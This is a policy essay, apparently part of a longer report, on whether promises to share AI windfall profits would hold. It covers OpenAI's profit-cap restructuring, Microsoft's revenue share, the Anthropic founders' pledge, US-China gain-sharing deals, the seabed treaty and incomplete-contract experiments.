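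O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a company can't escape its obligation by selling the AI, because the sale price counts as profit. If it sells the AI for $3 trillion, it owes the promised share of that sum. This works if the company receives the AI's full value, but not if it sells before buyers know what the AI is worth or if the buyer pays the shareholders directly. O'Keefe and colleagues would also count the profits of subsidiaries. They point out that American courts have traditionally favoured charities that try to enforce a promised gift.

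Careful drafting could help in England too. The contract could require the company to give notice before it transfers its technology and to act in good faith, though English courts tend to read good-faith duties narrowly. The company could also promise a special class of shares instead of money, because courts are more willing to order someone to hand over a thing that the recipient can't buy elsewhere.

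English law may also conflict with the model. Bova and colleagues want every competitor to sign, but if AI companies advertised their signatures and urged rivals to sign too, the British competition authority could conceivably treat this as collusion. The contracts would then be void. *England & Wales & Windfalls* considers this unlikely but worth guarding against.

This assumes that courts still have power over the company. A company with large obligations under the brackets would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, and O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that it might bribe or threaten officials. Among other safeguards, they suggest giving the organisation that distributes the money access to any AI that would help the company in court.

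### Investors may prefer a company that has not signed

An investor choosing between two similar AI companies will probably prefer the one that hasn't promised to give away part of its largest profits. If enough investors do this, the companies most willing to share will be less likely to outcompete the others. O'Keefe and colleagues call this a valid concern. Their best answer is for the company to donate shares, and to sell new investors preferred shares that rank ahead of the donated ones. Existing shareholders then bear the cost of the promise instead of new investors.

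Requiring everyone to sign would also solve the problem, since investors would have no unbound competitor to turn to. But a single refusal would then keep the contract from taking effect.

### OpenAI caps its investors' profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work at least as well as people, benefits everyone. In 2019 it created a for-profit company to raise money and limited what investors and employees could earn from it. The nonprofit would receive everything above the limit. OpenAI said at the time that its first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

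The cap was not entirely fixed. OpenAI negotiated it separately with each investor, and Fortune (2019) reported that investors after the first round would have different caps. *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* reports that the multiples had fallen to single digits by 2021. The post also cites 2023 press reports that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, a change that OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would exceed 600 times after ten years and reach about 9,500 times after 25. Investors who had not already reached their cap would never reach it if the company's value grew by less than 20 percent a year.

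In December 2024, OpenAI announced that it planned to change its structure, which was making it harder to raise money (Fortune, 2024). Under the first plan, the nonprofit would have lost control of the company and received a stake reportedly worth about $30 billion. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, then negotiated with OpenAI for nearly a year.

The two sides settled in October 2025. The company dropped the caps and became a public benefit corporation, which is supposed to pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the shares, worth about $130 billion at the time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. It also received a warrant, a right to buy more shares later at a set price. The warrant gives the foundation an undisclosed number of extra shares, but only if the share price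 has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

### What the nonprofit gave up

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, cites the financial columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the old caps would have let investors receive about $272 billion in total. The table uses that estimate to show what the nonprofit would receive if the company paid out its whole value at once. The third column assumes every cap has risen by 20 percent a year for ten years, so investors can receive about $1.7 trillion before the nonprofit receives anything.

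| Company's value | Original caps | Caps after ten years of rising | 26 percent stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $0 | $52 billion |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $3.3 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $30 trillion | $29.7 trillion | $28.3 trillion | $7.8 trillion |

(The last column leaves out the warrant and assumes that the company issues no new shares. The two cap columns leave out a stake of about 2 percent that the nonprofit reportedly already held.)

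The nonprofit would do better under the original caps than with its stake once the company is worth more than about $368 billion, and it was already worth about $500 billion in October 2025. If the caps had risen by the reported 20 percent a year for ten years, that threshold would be about $2.3 trillion. The rise could therefore have cost the nonprofit a great deal even without the restructuring.

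The nonprofit's old claim was probably worth more than the $228 billion in the table, because the company's future value was uncertain. If the company had an even chance of ending up worth $1 trillion or nothing, its average value would be $500 billion. Under the original caps, the nonprofit would have received either $728 billion or nothing, an average of $364 billion. Its stake would average $130 billion. The nonprofit gave up the claim that pays most in an AI windfall for one that also pays if the company has ordinary success.

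The warrant makes up for some of this. If the company were worth $10 trillion after 15 years, the original caps would have given the nonprofit $9.7 trillion. Even if the warrant gave the foundation every dollar above a tenfold rise, its total would be only $6.3 trillion. But if the caps had risen by 20 percent a year, the nonprofit would have received $5.8 trillion, which a very generous warrant could match.

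A tenfold rise in 15 years requires growth of 16.6 percent a year, which would be exceptional today. But if the whole economy were growing by 25 percent a year, a company that only kept pace would achieve a tenfold rise in under 11 years.

### Was the change necessary?

OpenAI's main argument was that it needed money. Bret Taylor, who chairs its board, said in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* that the change would let the company raise the capital its mission required. OpenAI also expected ordinary shares to help it attract and keep staff.

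The second argument was that, under the caps, the nonprofit might have waited many years for its money. Taylor (2025) emphasised in *Built to benefit everyone* that the foundation would now have major resources before AGI arrived. The foundation planned to start with $25 billion for health research and protection against AI's risks. Its stake would also gain value whenever the company did, and Taylor argued that the business itself would advance the mission alongside the foundation's grants.

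The cap's design gives OpenAI's case some support. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted a company always to gain from higher profits, so their top bracket takes only half, whereas OpenAI's cap took everything above it. At a company value of $5 trillion, removing the original caps would be worth about $3.4 trillion to investors and staff, so they would have had a strong reason to attack the promise just as it began to matter.

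Mowshowitz calls the change a theft of more than $250 billion from the nonprofit, and perhaps more than $500 billion. He accepts that new investors might have insisted on uncapped shares, but argues that OpenAI could have sold them such shares and kept the caps on existing investments. He also dismisses the idea that existing investors would have demanded their money back, because those who had invested when the company was worth less than $200 billion were unlikely to want a refund once it was worth $500 billion.

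His argument is consistent with who gained from the change. SoftBank was investing $30 billion and would have had to receive $3 trillion to reach a hundredfold cap, so such a cap would hardly have mattered to it. Advisor Perspectives (2025) named early investors such as Khosla Ventures and Peter Thiel among those who stood to gain more from lifting the cap. However, early investors may have had enough influence to block a new structure that left their own caps in place. Mowshowitz acknowledges that OpenAI may have faced such obstacles.

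He also objects to calling the outcome a win for the nonprofit because it was better than the December 2024 plan. A mugger who demands all your money and settles for half, he argues, has still robbed you. OpenAI had promised much more in 2019. Greg Brockman, its president, had said that if the company succeeded beyond any existing one, "all but a fraction is returned to the world".

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by legal advocates and a former OpenAI employee, is more measured. The signatories welcome 20 concessions that the attorneys general obtained, including the foundation's power to stop the release of an unsafe model. But they consider the deal a loss for the public unless the stake and warrant together match the expected value of the old claim. Outsiders can't check this, because OpenAI has disclosed neither the details of the old caps nor the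 full terms of the warrant. The signatories also worry that the 15-year deadline gives the foundation a reason to favour speed when caution would serve the public better.

The journalist Garrison Lovely used estimates by the economist Anton Korinek to describe an extreme scenario in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion. Microsoft would have received less than 1 percent of that under the old caps. With the 27 percent stake it received in October 2025, it would get about $8.3 trillion. Mowshowitz calls the valuation silly, but he argues plausibly that most of the money OpenAI might ever make would come in futures where its profits exceed $1 trillion, which are also the futures where the caps would have been worth most to the public.

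The promise could change partly because the nonprofit that was to receive the profits also governed the company that would pay them. The public, for whose benefit the nonprofit held its claim, had no vote. The main outsiders with the power to object were the attorneys general, and the nonprofit's terms improved considerably during their negotiations. In the first plan, the nonprofit's stake was between 9 and 19 percent of the company, depending on the valuation.

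The same weakness remains because, as of the restructuring, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Mowshowitz doesn't expect the company to honour the warrant, since the nonprofit has already lost one claim to future profits. That is only a prediction, but if the company tried to change the warrant, most of the people deciding whether to resist would be its own directors.

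### Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue

OpenAI has also renegotiated a promise to Microsoft, its largest early backer, which has plenty of lawyers to defend its interests. OpenAI agreed to pay Microsoft roughly 20 percent of its revenue. A separate part of the deal gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology but excluded AGI. Because AGI has no agreed definition, OpenAI could greatly reduce what Microsoft received by announcing that it had built it.

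The companies revised this arrangement in October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that an independent expert panel would now verify any claim that OpenAI had reached AGI, and that Microsoft would keep access to the technology through 2032 even if OpenAI had reached it. The revenue share would continue until the panel confirmed AGI, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. That made it harder for OpenAI to stop paying unilaterally, but the panel would still have had to decide a vague question with tens of billions of dollars at stake.

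In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the link between payments and AGI, and capped the payments at $38 billion. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn*, citing The Information, reported that the cap could save OpenAI an estimated $97 billion through 2030. Those figures imply that Microsoft would have received about $135 billion without the cap. At a rate of 20 percent, OpenAI would owe that amount on revenue of $675 billion, but it reaches the cap at $190 billion. If OpenAI grows as expected, Microsoft's effective share falls to less than 6 percent.

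SK hynix's workers had fought to remove a cap, but Microsoft could more easily accept one because it owned part of the company paying it. Its stake in OpenAI was about 27 percent, so roughly $26 billion of the $97 billion would stay with it as a shareholder, before tax and any dilution. That stake was worth about $135 billion in October 2025, and smaller payments could raise its value as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. Microsoft also no longer had to worry that a finding of AGI would end the payments early.

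Both parties to this renegotiation could protect themselves, and both may have come out ahead, yet they rewrote the terms twice in about six months. No recipient of the promise to the public was in a comparable position to bargain over it.

### What would enforce the Anthropic founders' pledge?

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, Fortune reported in October 2026, when Anthropic filed to go public. They made the pledges as individuals, so other shareholders have no reason to challenge them. As with any promised share, the amount pledged grows with the company's value.

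Growth should make the pledge easier to keep in one respect. If a founder's shares rose from $10 billion to $100 billion, the fifth left after giving would rise from $2 billion to $20 billion, and few people would live much differently on $100 billion than on $20 billion. The founders can also give away their other shares without losing control of the company, because a single share held through their joint company carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything except the election of most of the board.

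Whether anyone could sue depends on what the founders signed and with whom. A promise to a charity can be binding even if the charity has done nothing in response, according to a widely used statement of American contract law cited by O'Keefe and colleagues. California, where Anthropic is based, requires that someone has acted on the promise. A charity that had started a programme because a founder promised to pay for it might have a case. If a founder has only announced an intention to give to good causes, it is hard to see who could sue.

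The Giving Pledge, through which billionaires promise to donate more than half their wealth, is not legally binding. The Founders Pledge is binding and commits entrepreneurs to donate a set percentage of what they receive when they sell their shares, but it doesn't require them to sell.

Delay may therefore be a bigger risk than open refusal. If the shares are growing by 25 percent a year, a founder can sincerely argue that waiting ten years will give charities more than nine times as much, and can make the same argument again ten years later. If the pledge has no deadline, the founder could delay for life without breaking it, while the people the money was supposed to help went without it during the years when AI was changing the economy fastest.

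Anthropic's founders could remove most of this uncertainty by transferring the shares to a charity now. They could then no longer break their promise, and state attorneys general could supervise how the charity used its assets. But OpenAI's nonprofit already had a legal claim to the profits above the cap, and its board agreed to exchange that claim. The charity would protect the public better if most of its directors had no connection to Anthropic.

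## Could rival states agree in advance to divide the gains?

When OpenAI rewrote its promise to the public, two state attorneys general could bargain over the new terms. But if the United States and China agreed to share the gains from AI, no official or court would have power over both. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that both countries could still benefit from such a deal, provided they sign it before either knows which of them will dominate.

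### What an even split is worth to a cautious state

In the group's example, two countries each control 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it can take nearly everything. Each country has an even chance of winning, and the winner ends up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1.

On average, this gamble gives each country about 5,000 units, the same as an even split. But Forethought assumes that governments care about orders of magnitude, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. If utility is the base-10 logarithm of resources, winning is worth 4 and losing is worth 0, so an even gamble is worth 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split therefore gives each country fifty times the minimum it would accept instead of gambling.

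The size of that gain depends heavily on the assumption that utility is logarithmic. If utility were the square root of resources, the gamble would be worth about 2,550 certain units, and an even split would give each country only about twice that. A government would gain nothing by splitting if it valued every extra unit equally or cared only about being ahead of its rival.

But the argument doesn't require the two countries to agree on the odds. If each believes it has an 80 percent chance of winning, each will insist on at least 1,585 units, which leaves plenty to divide. Overconfidence rules out an even split only if one of them puts its own chances above about 92 percent (or 70 percent with the square root).

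### Why the deal gets harder as one side pulls ahead

A country with probability p of winning will accept no less than 10^(4p) units. The table shows each country's minimum at different odds, and how many of the 10,000 units remain to bargain over.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader accepts | Least its rival accepts | Units left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 |
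| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

If the leader has a 95 percent chance of winning, it would reject an even split because it wants more than 5,000 units. At 99 percent, a deal is still possible, but the leader would take at least 91 percent of everything. If the leader is certain to win, its rival has nothing to offer in a deal.

Waiting also reduces the gain on average. Suppose the leader's chance is 80 percent now and is equally likely to be 70 or 90 percent next year. The units left over fall from 8,409 to an average of 7,685, because widening the gap reduces the gain by more than narrowing it increases the gain.

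The leader may want to wait anyway. If the two countries always divide the leftover units equally, the leader gets 5,789 units by signing now, but it values the chance to sign next year as much as 6,091 guaranteed units. Waiting is worse for its rival, which gets 4,211 units now and values next year's chance at only 3,759. If the rival gave the leader 400 units to sign now, both would do better than by waiting. Forethought concludes from this kind of reasoning that both countries should want to sign early. In practice, the weaker government would have to admit that it was behind and accept a smaller share.

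The same arithmetic applies after the countries sign. A country with 5,000 units under the deal could break it and try for all 10,000, at the risk of ending up with 1. It should do so only if its chance of success is above 92 percent. If the total turned out to be a million units instead, the threshold would rise to 95 percent. In this example, unexpected growth makes the deal slightly safer if it benefits both countries, but can end the deal if it gives one of them a decisive lead. Powell's condition for war involves the same danger, a shift in power too fast for the two sides to bargain around.

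### What could hold two great powers to the deal?

Enforcement has to keep either country from becoming confident that it could break the deal and win. In the most familiar method, both countries grow in step, inspect each other and retaliate against small breaches before they become large ones. The SALT and START treaties on nuclear weapons also relied on satellites and inspections. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that each side remained vulnerable to the other. A deal between two AI powers could likewise leave each able to disable the other's systems.

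An agreement to divide the gains fails if one country can build up the decisive technology in secret, which Forethought thinks may be relatively easy. Fast growth makes the problem worse. Hiding a year's growth gains a country very little if its economy grows by 2 percent a year, but if its AI capacity doubles every year, it ends up with twice the capacity its rival believes it has. Inspectors would therefore have to visit more often as growth sped up.

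AI could make threats more believable. A government that breaks a deal may hope that its rival will back down because retaliating would hurt the rival too. A country could remove that hope by putting AI systems in charge of retaliation. The Soviet Union's "Dead Hand", a system for launching nuclear missiles even after an attack had killed the leadership, was a crude version of this. An AI system could match its response to the size of the breach. A country could also install AI systems that would damage its own infrastructure if it broke the deal.

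Its rival would then need to check that those systems would act as promised and that no hidden system could override them. That may be as hard as checking for secret weapons. An AI that nobody could overrule would also be dangerous if it mistook an accident for a breach.

The two countries could also build an enforcer together, such as an independent military run by AI systems that follow the treaty. In the past, whoever captured a force that powerful could have used it to dominate everyone else, but Forethought suggests that jointly designed AI systems could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify. This is the most speculative of the proposals, since each country would have a strong reason to hide a back door in the design. The enforcer would also need a share of both countries' growth, because a force that could deter them today would be far too weak once their economies had grown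 ninefold.

The countries could instead merge some of their functions, as members of the European Union did with trade policy and, in many cases, their currencies. They might develop the most advanced AI jointly, which would make it harder for either to pull ahead alone.

Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, but is more hopeful than not, partly because the countries could combine several methods. The deal also doesn't have to be certain to hold to be worth signing. Suppose a country expects to be left with 1 unit if the deal fails. In the original example, it would still prefer signing to an even gamble if the deal had more than a 54 percent chance of holding. The threshold is this low because the gamble already carries a 50 percent chance of the same loss.

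### How an expiry date can start a race

A more modest deal would cover only resources likely to be useful within, say, 20 years, and leave the rest for later talks. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be to them. According to Forethought, this may have made the treaty possible.

But the stronger country will get better terms in the next round, and both countries know when that round will take place. At even odds, each would get 5,000 units. If one had raised its odds to 80 percent, it would get 5,789 and its rival 4,211. Each stands to gain 789 units by pulling ahead before the talks and to lose as much by falling behind. If each spends 500 units on the race and neither gets ahead, each ends up 500 units worse off.

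The threat of ending cooperation also weakens as the expiry date approaches. If both countries expect the other to cheat in the final year, neither has much reason to comply the year before, and the agreement can unravel long before it expires. The final years matter more when growth is fast. An economy that grows by 25 percent a year produces 68 percent of the output covered by a 20-year deal in the last five years, compared with 29 percent at 2 percent growth.

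### Smaller bargains over money and access

Most proposals for sharing AI's gains between countries would require much less of the leading states. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three things those states could share: resources for building AI, such as computing power and data; access to finished AI systems; and money. The money could come as cash transfers, shares in AI companies or payments from a global development fund.

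In return, the recipients could follow common safety standards, help enforce limits on chip exports or give up their own risky AI programmes. Dennis and colleagues cite Atoms for Peace, an American programme that promoted peaceful uses of nuclear technology while trying to limit its dangers. A state that expects a reliable share of the gains also has less to fear from losing the race, so it may be less inclined to cut corners on safety.

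In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen considers such bargains from the American side and distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power. The United States could share benefits with its allies by giving them monitored access to AI models one to three generations behind its best, without losing its lead. Justen doubts that such benefits would persuade China to halt its most advanced AI work, since the United States could later withdraw them. The United States might also have to share power, perhaps by giving China the weights of its best models, the files needed to run them independently, or a veto over key decisions. Otherwise, China might attack American data centres before the United States became too strong, as Fearon's declining state may fight before it weakens further.

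Sharing can also backfire. Dennis and colleagues write that in some models of AI competition, giving technology to a lagging state could encourage it to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. Justen adds that states might speed up their AI programmes to be offered more for slowing them down. Even cash, which would narrow the technological gap less directly than model weights, could reward a state for threatening to race.

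Actual commitments have been tiny by comparison. An American partnership to widen access to AI in developing countries came with a pledge of $100 million, or about 14 cents for each of the nearly 700 million people who live in extreme poverty.

### Would the leader still pay after a jump in its own growth?

That depends mainly on whether the leader would still need anything from the recipients. The United States has had to coordinate its controls on chip exports with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so those governments have something valuable to withhold, while most countries have much less.

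The earlier model of a payer's choice gives a rough idea of how much this matters. At 25 percent growth, a payer that would lose a fifth of its income after a breakdown would keep a promise to share up to 16 percent of its income. If a technological breakthrough cut that loss to 1 percent, the limit would fall to about 0.8 percent, which is more than $230 billion a year for a $30 trillion economy. A useful amount of sharing could therefore survive a large loss of leverage, but a promise to share a tenth of national income could not.

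Justen lists several ways to make a promise more credible. The leader could build a record of keeping smaller promises, accept outside inspectors, or proceed in steps that either side can reverse. For example, China could pause its AI programme without dismantling it, and restart it if the United States stopped sharing. Each side could also put something valuable in escrow and lose it by breaking the agreement. But growth would undermine a fixed deposit, because a sum that was painful to lose at signing could be trivial to a country whose economy had since grown ninefold.

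The leader might eventually be able to break almost any promise with little harm to itself, and Justen leaves open how its promises could then remain credible. If other states expect the leader to gain this power, even wrongly, they may refuse deals that would have benefited everyone.

A broken promise could leave recipients worse off than no promise at all. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country could become more vulnerable if it planned around shared benefits and they suddenly stopped. Access to a model that runs abroad is especially risky because the provider can cut it off at any time. Money already paid and data centres on the recipient's own land are much harder to take back, although the data centres still need new chips.

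Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, point out that earlier schemes have rarely reduced imbalances of power. Poorer countries have shared genetic resources for medical research, but usually without getting the resulting benefits, such as pandemic-related products. Wiaterek and Snoeij want these countries to use whatever leverage they have. India, for example, is the largest open market for the big technology companies and OpenAI's second-largest market. That gives it strong leverage now, but this would weaken if Indian wages stopped growing and AI companies sold mostly to other automated firms.

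### The seabed terms that changed before anyone mined

States have already tried to agree in advance on how to share a windfall from a new technology. In the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, they declared the minerals of the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind. The convention provided for an International Seabed Authority with its own mining company, the Enterprise. Member states had to help finance the Enterprise's first mine, and private miners had to transfer technology to it and to developing countries. The convention also limited seabed production to protect countries that mined the same minerals on land.

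President Reagan announced in 1982 that the United States would not sign the Convention because of objections to its mining rules, according to *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention*. Most other industrial states signed but held off joining. The UN began informal talks in 1990 to bring them in, and in 1994 the states rewrote the terms.

The UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) overrides Part XI wherever the two conflict. It removed the duty to finance the Enterprise's mine, the compulsory transfer of technology and the production limits. Developing countries now had to seek mining technology on "fair and reasonable commercial terms". A fund could help developing countries whose own mines suffered from the new competition, but its money could come only from voluntary contributions and from miners' payments left over after the Authority had covered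 its running costs.

The industrial states also gained more control over future decisions. Four of the 36 seats on the Authority's council go to large consumers or importers of the minerals, and the country with the largest economy can claim one of them if it joins. Another four go to leading investors in seabed mining. Once the Authority's experts recommend a mining plan, the council can reject it only with a two-thirds majority that includes a majority within each group. If all four investor states vote, any two of them can save a plan that every other member opposes.

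Brown (1995), in *The 1994 Agreement on the Implementation of Part XI*, describes the agreement as in effect a substantial amendment to the convention. It removed the obstacle to the main industrial powers joining. The seabed is still legally the common heritage of mankind, but the recipient states lost most of the terms that would have given them capital and technology. There had been no windfall, since commercial mining had not begun. The agreement refers to the "prolonged delay" in mining and to a growing reliance on market principles. The states with the technology got better terms by staying out, because the convention would have achieved little without them.

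This is a serious warning for plans to share AI's gains with every country, but it is less relevant to a deal between the United States and China. By 1982, a few industrial states already knew that they would do the mining and paying, so they lacked the uncertainty that makes an early deal attractive in Forethought's example. Most countries today can be fairly sure that they won't lead in AI, and the leaders know it too. Only the few states that could plausibly win or lose the race have a strong selfish reason to insure each other.

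### What Washington and Beijing discussed in 2026

The United States and China discussed AI several times in 2026, but the reported results include no plan to divide the gains. In September, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

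After Xi and President Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The same week, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, which is almost the opposite of the two countries growing in step.

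An incident channel could still be useful groundwork, since any larger deal would require each government to report to the other and believe the reports it received. The two countries have also kept a temporary bargain going by extending their trade truce to 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December. But a tariff truce is much easier to enforce than a division of future resources, because each side can see the other's tariffs and respond quickly.

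Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own AI chips. In Forethought's example, even a leader with a 90 percent chance of winning would prefer an even split to the gamble. The American government does not seem to see the choice that way. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and in Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. If his government values leadership for its own sake, and not only for the resources it would bring, an even split would mean giving up what it most wants to keep.

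## Which terms are most likely to last, and when should they stay open?

SK hynix and its unions fixed a percentage for ten years, and within one year they were arguing over whether it had to be paid in cash. Guyana and its oil companies agreed how to split the oil, but not whether a new project's costs could count against an older one. Economists call contracts like these incomplete, because they leave gaps for events the parties did not foresee or could not describe. Unexpectedly large growth tends to expose these gaps, so drafters have to decide which terms to fix and which to leave open.

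### Why nobody can write a rule for every future

Listing every relevant event in a contract is often impractical, so the parties could instead agree on a procedure for revising the terms later. Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, find that this works only within severe limits, because the parties can always tear up the old contract and write a new one.

A revision clause works only if at least one side would still want to insist on it when the time comes. Suppose a company and its union agree that if profits triple and they can't settle on a new bonus within a month, the factory will close until they do. They include the clause to make both sides bargain reasonably. If the month ends without a deal, though, closing the factory would hurt them both, so they cancel the clause.

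Leaving terms open also discourages investment. An engineer might spend two years learning a process that only one company uses. If the engineer and the company negotiate pay afterwards, the company can keep part of the gains from the training, so an engineer who expects this will learn less.

Hart and Moore (2008), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, argue that a contract determines what each party feels entitled to, and that a party who gets less than that will put less into the relationship. Workers whose contract sets a bonus of 10 percent expect 10 percent, but if the contract lets the company choose anything from 5 to 15 percent, some will feel entitled to 15 and resent getting 10. The parties can adapt a flexible contract to events, but they may quarrel over each adjustment.

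### A laboratory test of fixed and flexible prices

*Contracts as Reference Points—Experimental Evidence* (Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, 2011) tested this idea with 328 students in Zurich, who acted as buyers and sellers for 15 rounds. A product was worth 140 points to a buyer at normal quality and 100 at low quality. Making it cost the seller 20 points four times out of five and 80 points otherwise. Sellers could deliberately provide low quality, but this cost them an extra 5 points, so a seller who cared only about money would never do it.

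Before anyone knew the cost, each buyer chose either a rigid contract with a single price or a flexible one that let the buyer pick the price later from a range that went up to 140. Sellers then competed in an auction that set either the single price or the bottom of the range. The single price was always too low to cover the high cost, so when the cost was high, the two sides of a rigid contract didn't trade and got 10 points each.

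If everyone had cared only about money, buyers would have averaged 93 points with flexible contracts and 86 with rigid ones, but the results were quite different.

| | Rigid contract | Flexible contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average price when costs were low | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| Normal quality when costs were low | 94% | 75% |
| Normal quality when costs were high | No trade | 70% |
| Buyer's average profit | 77.9 | 68.9 |
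| Seller's average profit | 18.1 | 27.2 |

Sellers with flexible contracts sabotaged the product far more often, even though they earned more. The two sides' combined profit was about 96 points with either contract, so the poorer quality cancelled out the benefit of the extra trades.

In a variation, Fehr and colleagues lowered the top of the price range from 140 to 95, which left only one possible price when costs were high. Sellers then delivered normal quality in 95 percent of high-cost cases, up from 70 percent, although they were paid slightly less. When costs were low, the rate rose from 75 to 81 percent. A contract can therefore keep some flexibility without causing much resentment, as long as the range is narrow.

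In another variation, a random draw from the same distribution of prices replaced the auction. The share of sellers delivering normal quality under rigid contracts fell from 94 to 84 percent. Sellers seem to have put up with a low price more readily when competition had set it. Hardly any redistribution agreements come from a competitive market. A union usually bargains with one company, and a legislature sets a tax by vote. A fixed percentage may therefore settle fewer disputes in practice than it did in the Zurich experiment.

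The participants also could not renegotiate, as parties usually do after a growth surprise. *Reference Points in Renegotiations* (Bartling and Schmidt, 2012) compared sellers who were renegotiating a contract with sellers who had the same bargaining power but no earlier contract. According to the later version, *Reference Points, Social Norms, and Fairness in Contract Renegotiations*, the sellers with a contract asked for markups 45 percent lower. Having already signed a number seems to restrain people even when they are free to ask for more. That may be part of the reason SK hynix's managers never tried to lower the 10 percent.

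### Five designs compared

| Design | Failure it prevents | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed share of profits or output | The payment becomes trivial as the economy grows | Disputes over how to measure profit; a payer who stops paying |
| A rate that rises with profits | The payer keeps so much that the terms look unfair | Payments larger than the payer will tolerate |
| Scheduled reviews | Terms that no longer fit the facts | A struggle for bargaining power before each review |
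| Money paid early into a fund | A payer who stops paying later | A windfall that comes after the payment; raids on the fund |
| Ownership from the start | A payer who stops paying later | Dilution, cheap sales, taxes and seizure |

Under a fixed share, payments change by formula, so neither side makes a choice that the other could resent. This only works if both sides can check the measure used to calculate the share. Fehr and colleagues did not test contracts in which the price depends on conditions that only the two parties can observe, but they mention a likely problem: each side may persuade itself that conditions favour its own claim. Published operating profit leaves less room for this than a measure that the company and union define themselves.

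A rate that rises with profits deals with the weakness that Stroebel and van Benthem found in oil contracts, where companies kept so much at high prices that governments broke the terms. But it can also push payments above what owners would tolerate. Suppose owners promise 10 percent of their profits up to 50 and 30 percent of anything above that. In the earlier example of ten years of fast growth, their profits rise from 40 to 745 and their payment from 4 to 213.5, or 29 percent of profits. In the small model of a payer's choice, owners who would lose a fifth of their income after a breakdown would tolerate no more than 16 percent at that rate of growth. A steeply rising rate therefore works better in a tax that the state can enforce than in a promise that depends on the payer's goodwill.

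Reviews are usually scheduled by date, which makes little sense when growth is unpredictable. With reviews five years apart, output would grow by 10 percent between reviews if annual growth were 2 percent, but it would triple if annual growth were 25 percent. The parties could instead hold a review whenever output has risen by half since the last one, which would be about every twenty years at 2 percent growth and in less than two years at 25 percent. Frequent reviews would keep both sides fighting for better terms, but the parties could lower the stakes by limiting the rate a review can set to a range such as 8 to 12 percent. The Zurich results suggest that a narrow range would also cause less resentment.

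Paying early protects recipients if the payer later changes its mind, but as Forethought points out, escrow can't hold wealth that a party doesn't have yet. The result therefore depends on how the fund invests the money the payer already has. In ten years, 100 invested in bonds that pay 4 percent becomes 148. If it were invested in assets that kept pace with an economy growing by 25 percent a year, it would become 931. A fund meant to share in AI's gains therefore has to own assets that rise with them, which makes it a form of ownership.

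### Is an asset safer than a promise?

A yearly transfer depends on the payer acting every year, whereas shareholders keep their claim unless someone acts to reduce it, for example by passing a law or issuing new shares. The value of the shares rises with the company's, without a new negotiation. Shares can also carry votes, which give recipients some say in what the company does.

But ownership can still lose its value. Suppose a company sells enough new shares every year for the new investors to own a tenth of it. After ten years, a stake that began at 50 percent has fallen to 17 percent. The new investors' money makes the company more valuable, so the stake may not lose value at once, but it earns a much smaller part of any later windfall. A government can also tax the dividends heavily or seize the shares, and a controlling owner can refuse to pay dividends at all. Those who hold a claim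 on the public's behalf can bargain it away, as the board of OpenAI's nonprofit did.

Recipients may also sell too early. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for an equal share of national wealth. According to Forethought, hyperinflation had left most people short of money and few knew anything about stock markets, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums. A small group of insiders ended up with much of the wealth, even though the state had kept its promise to hand out equal shares.

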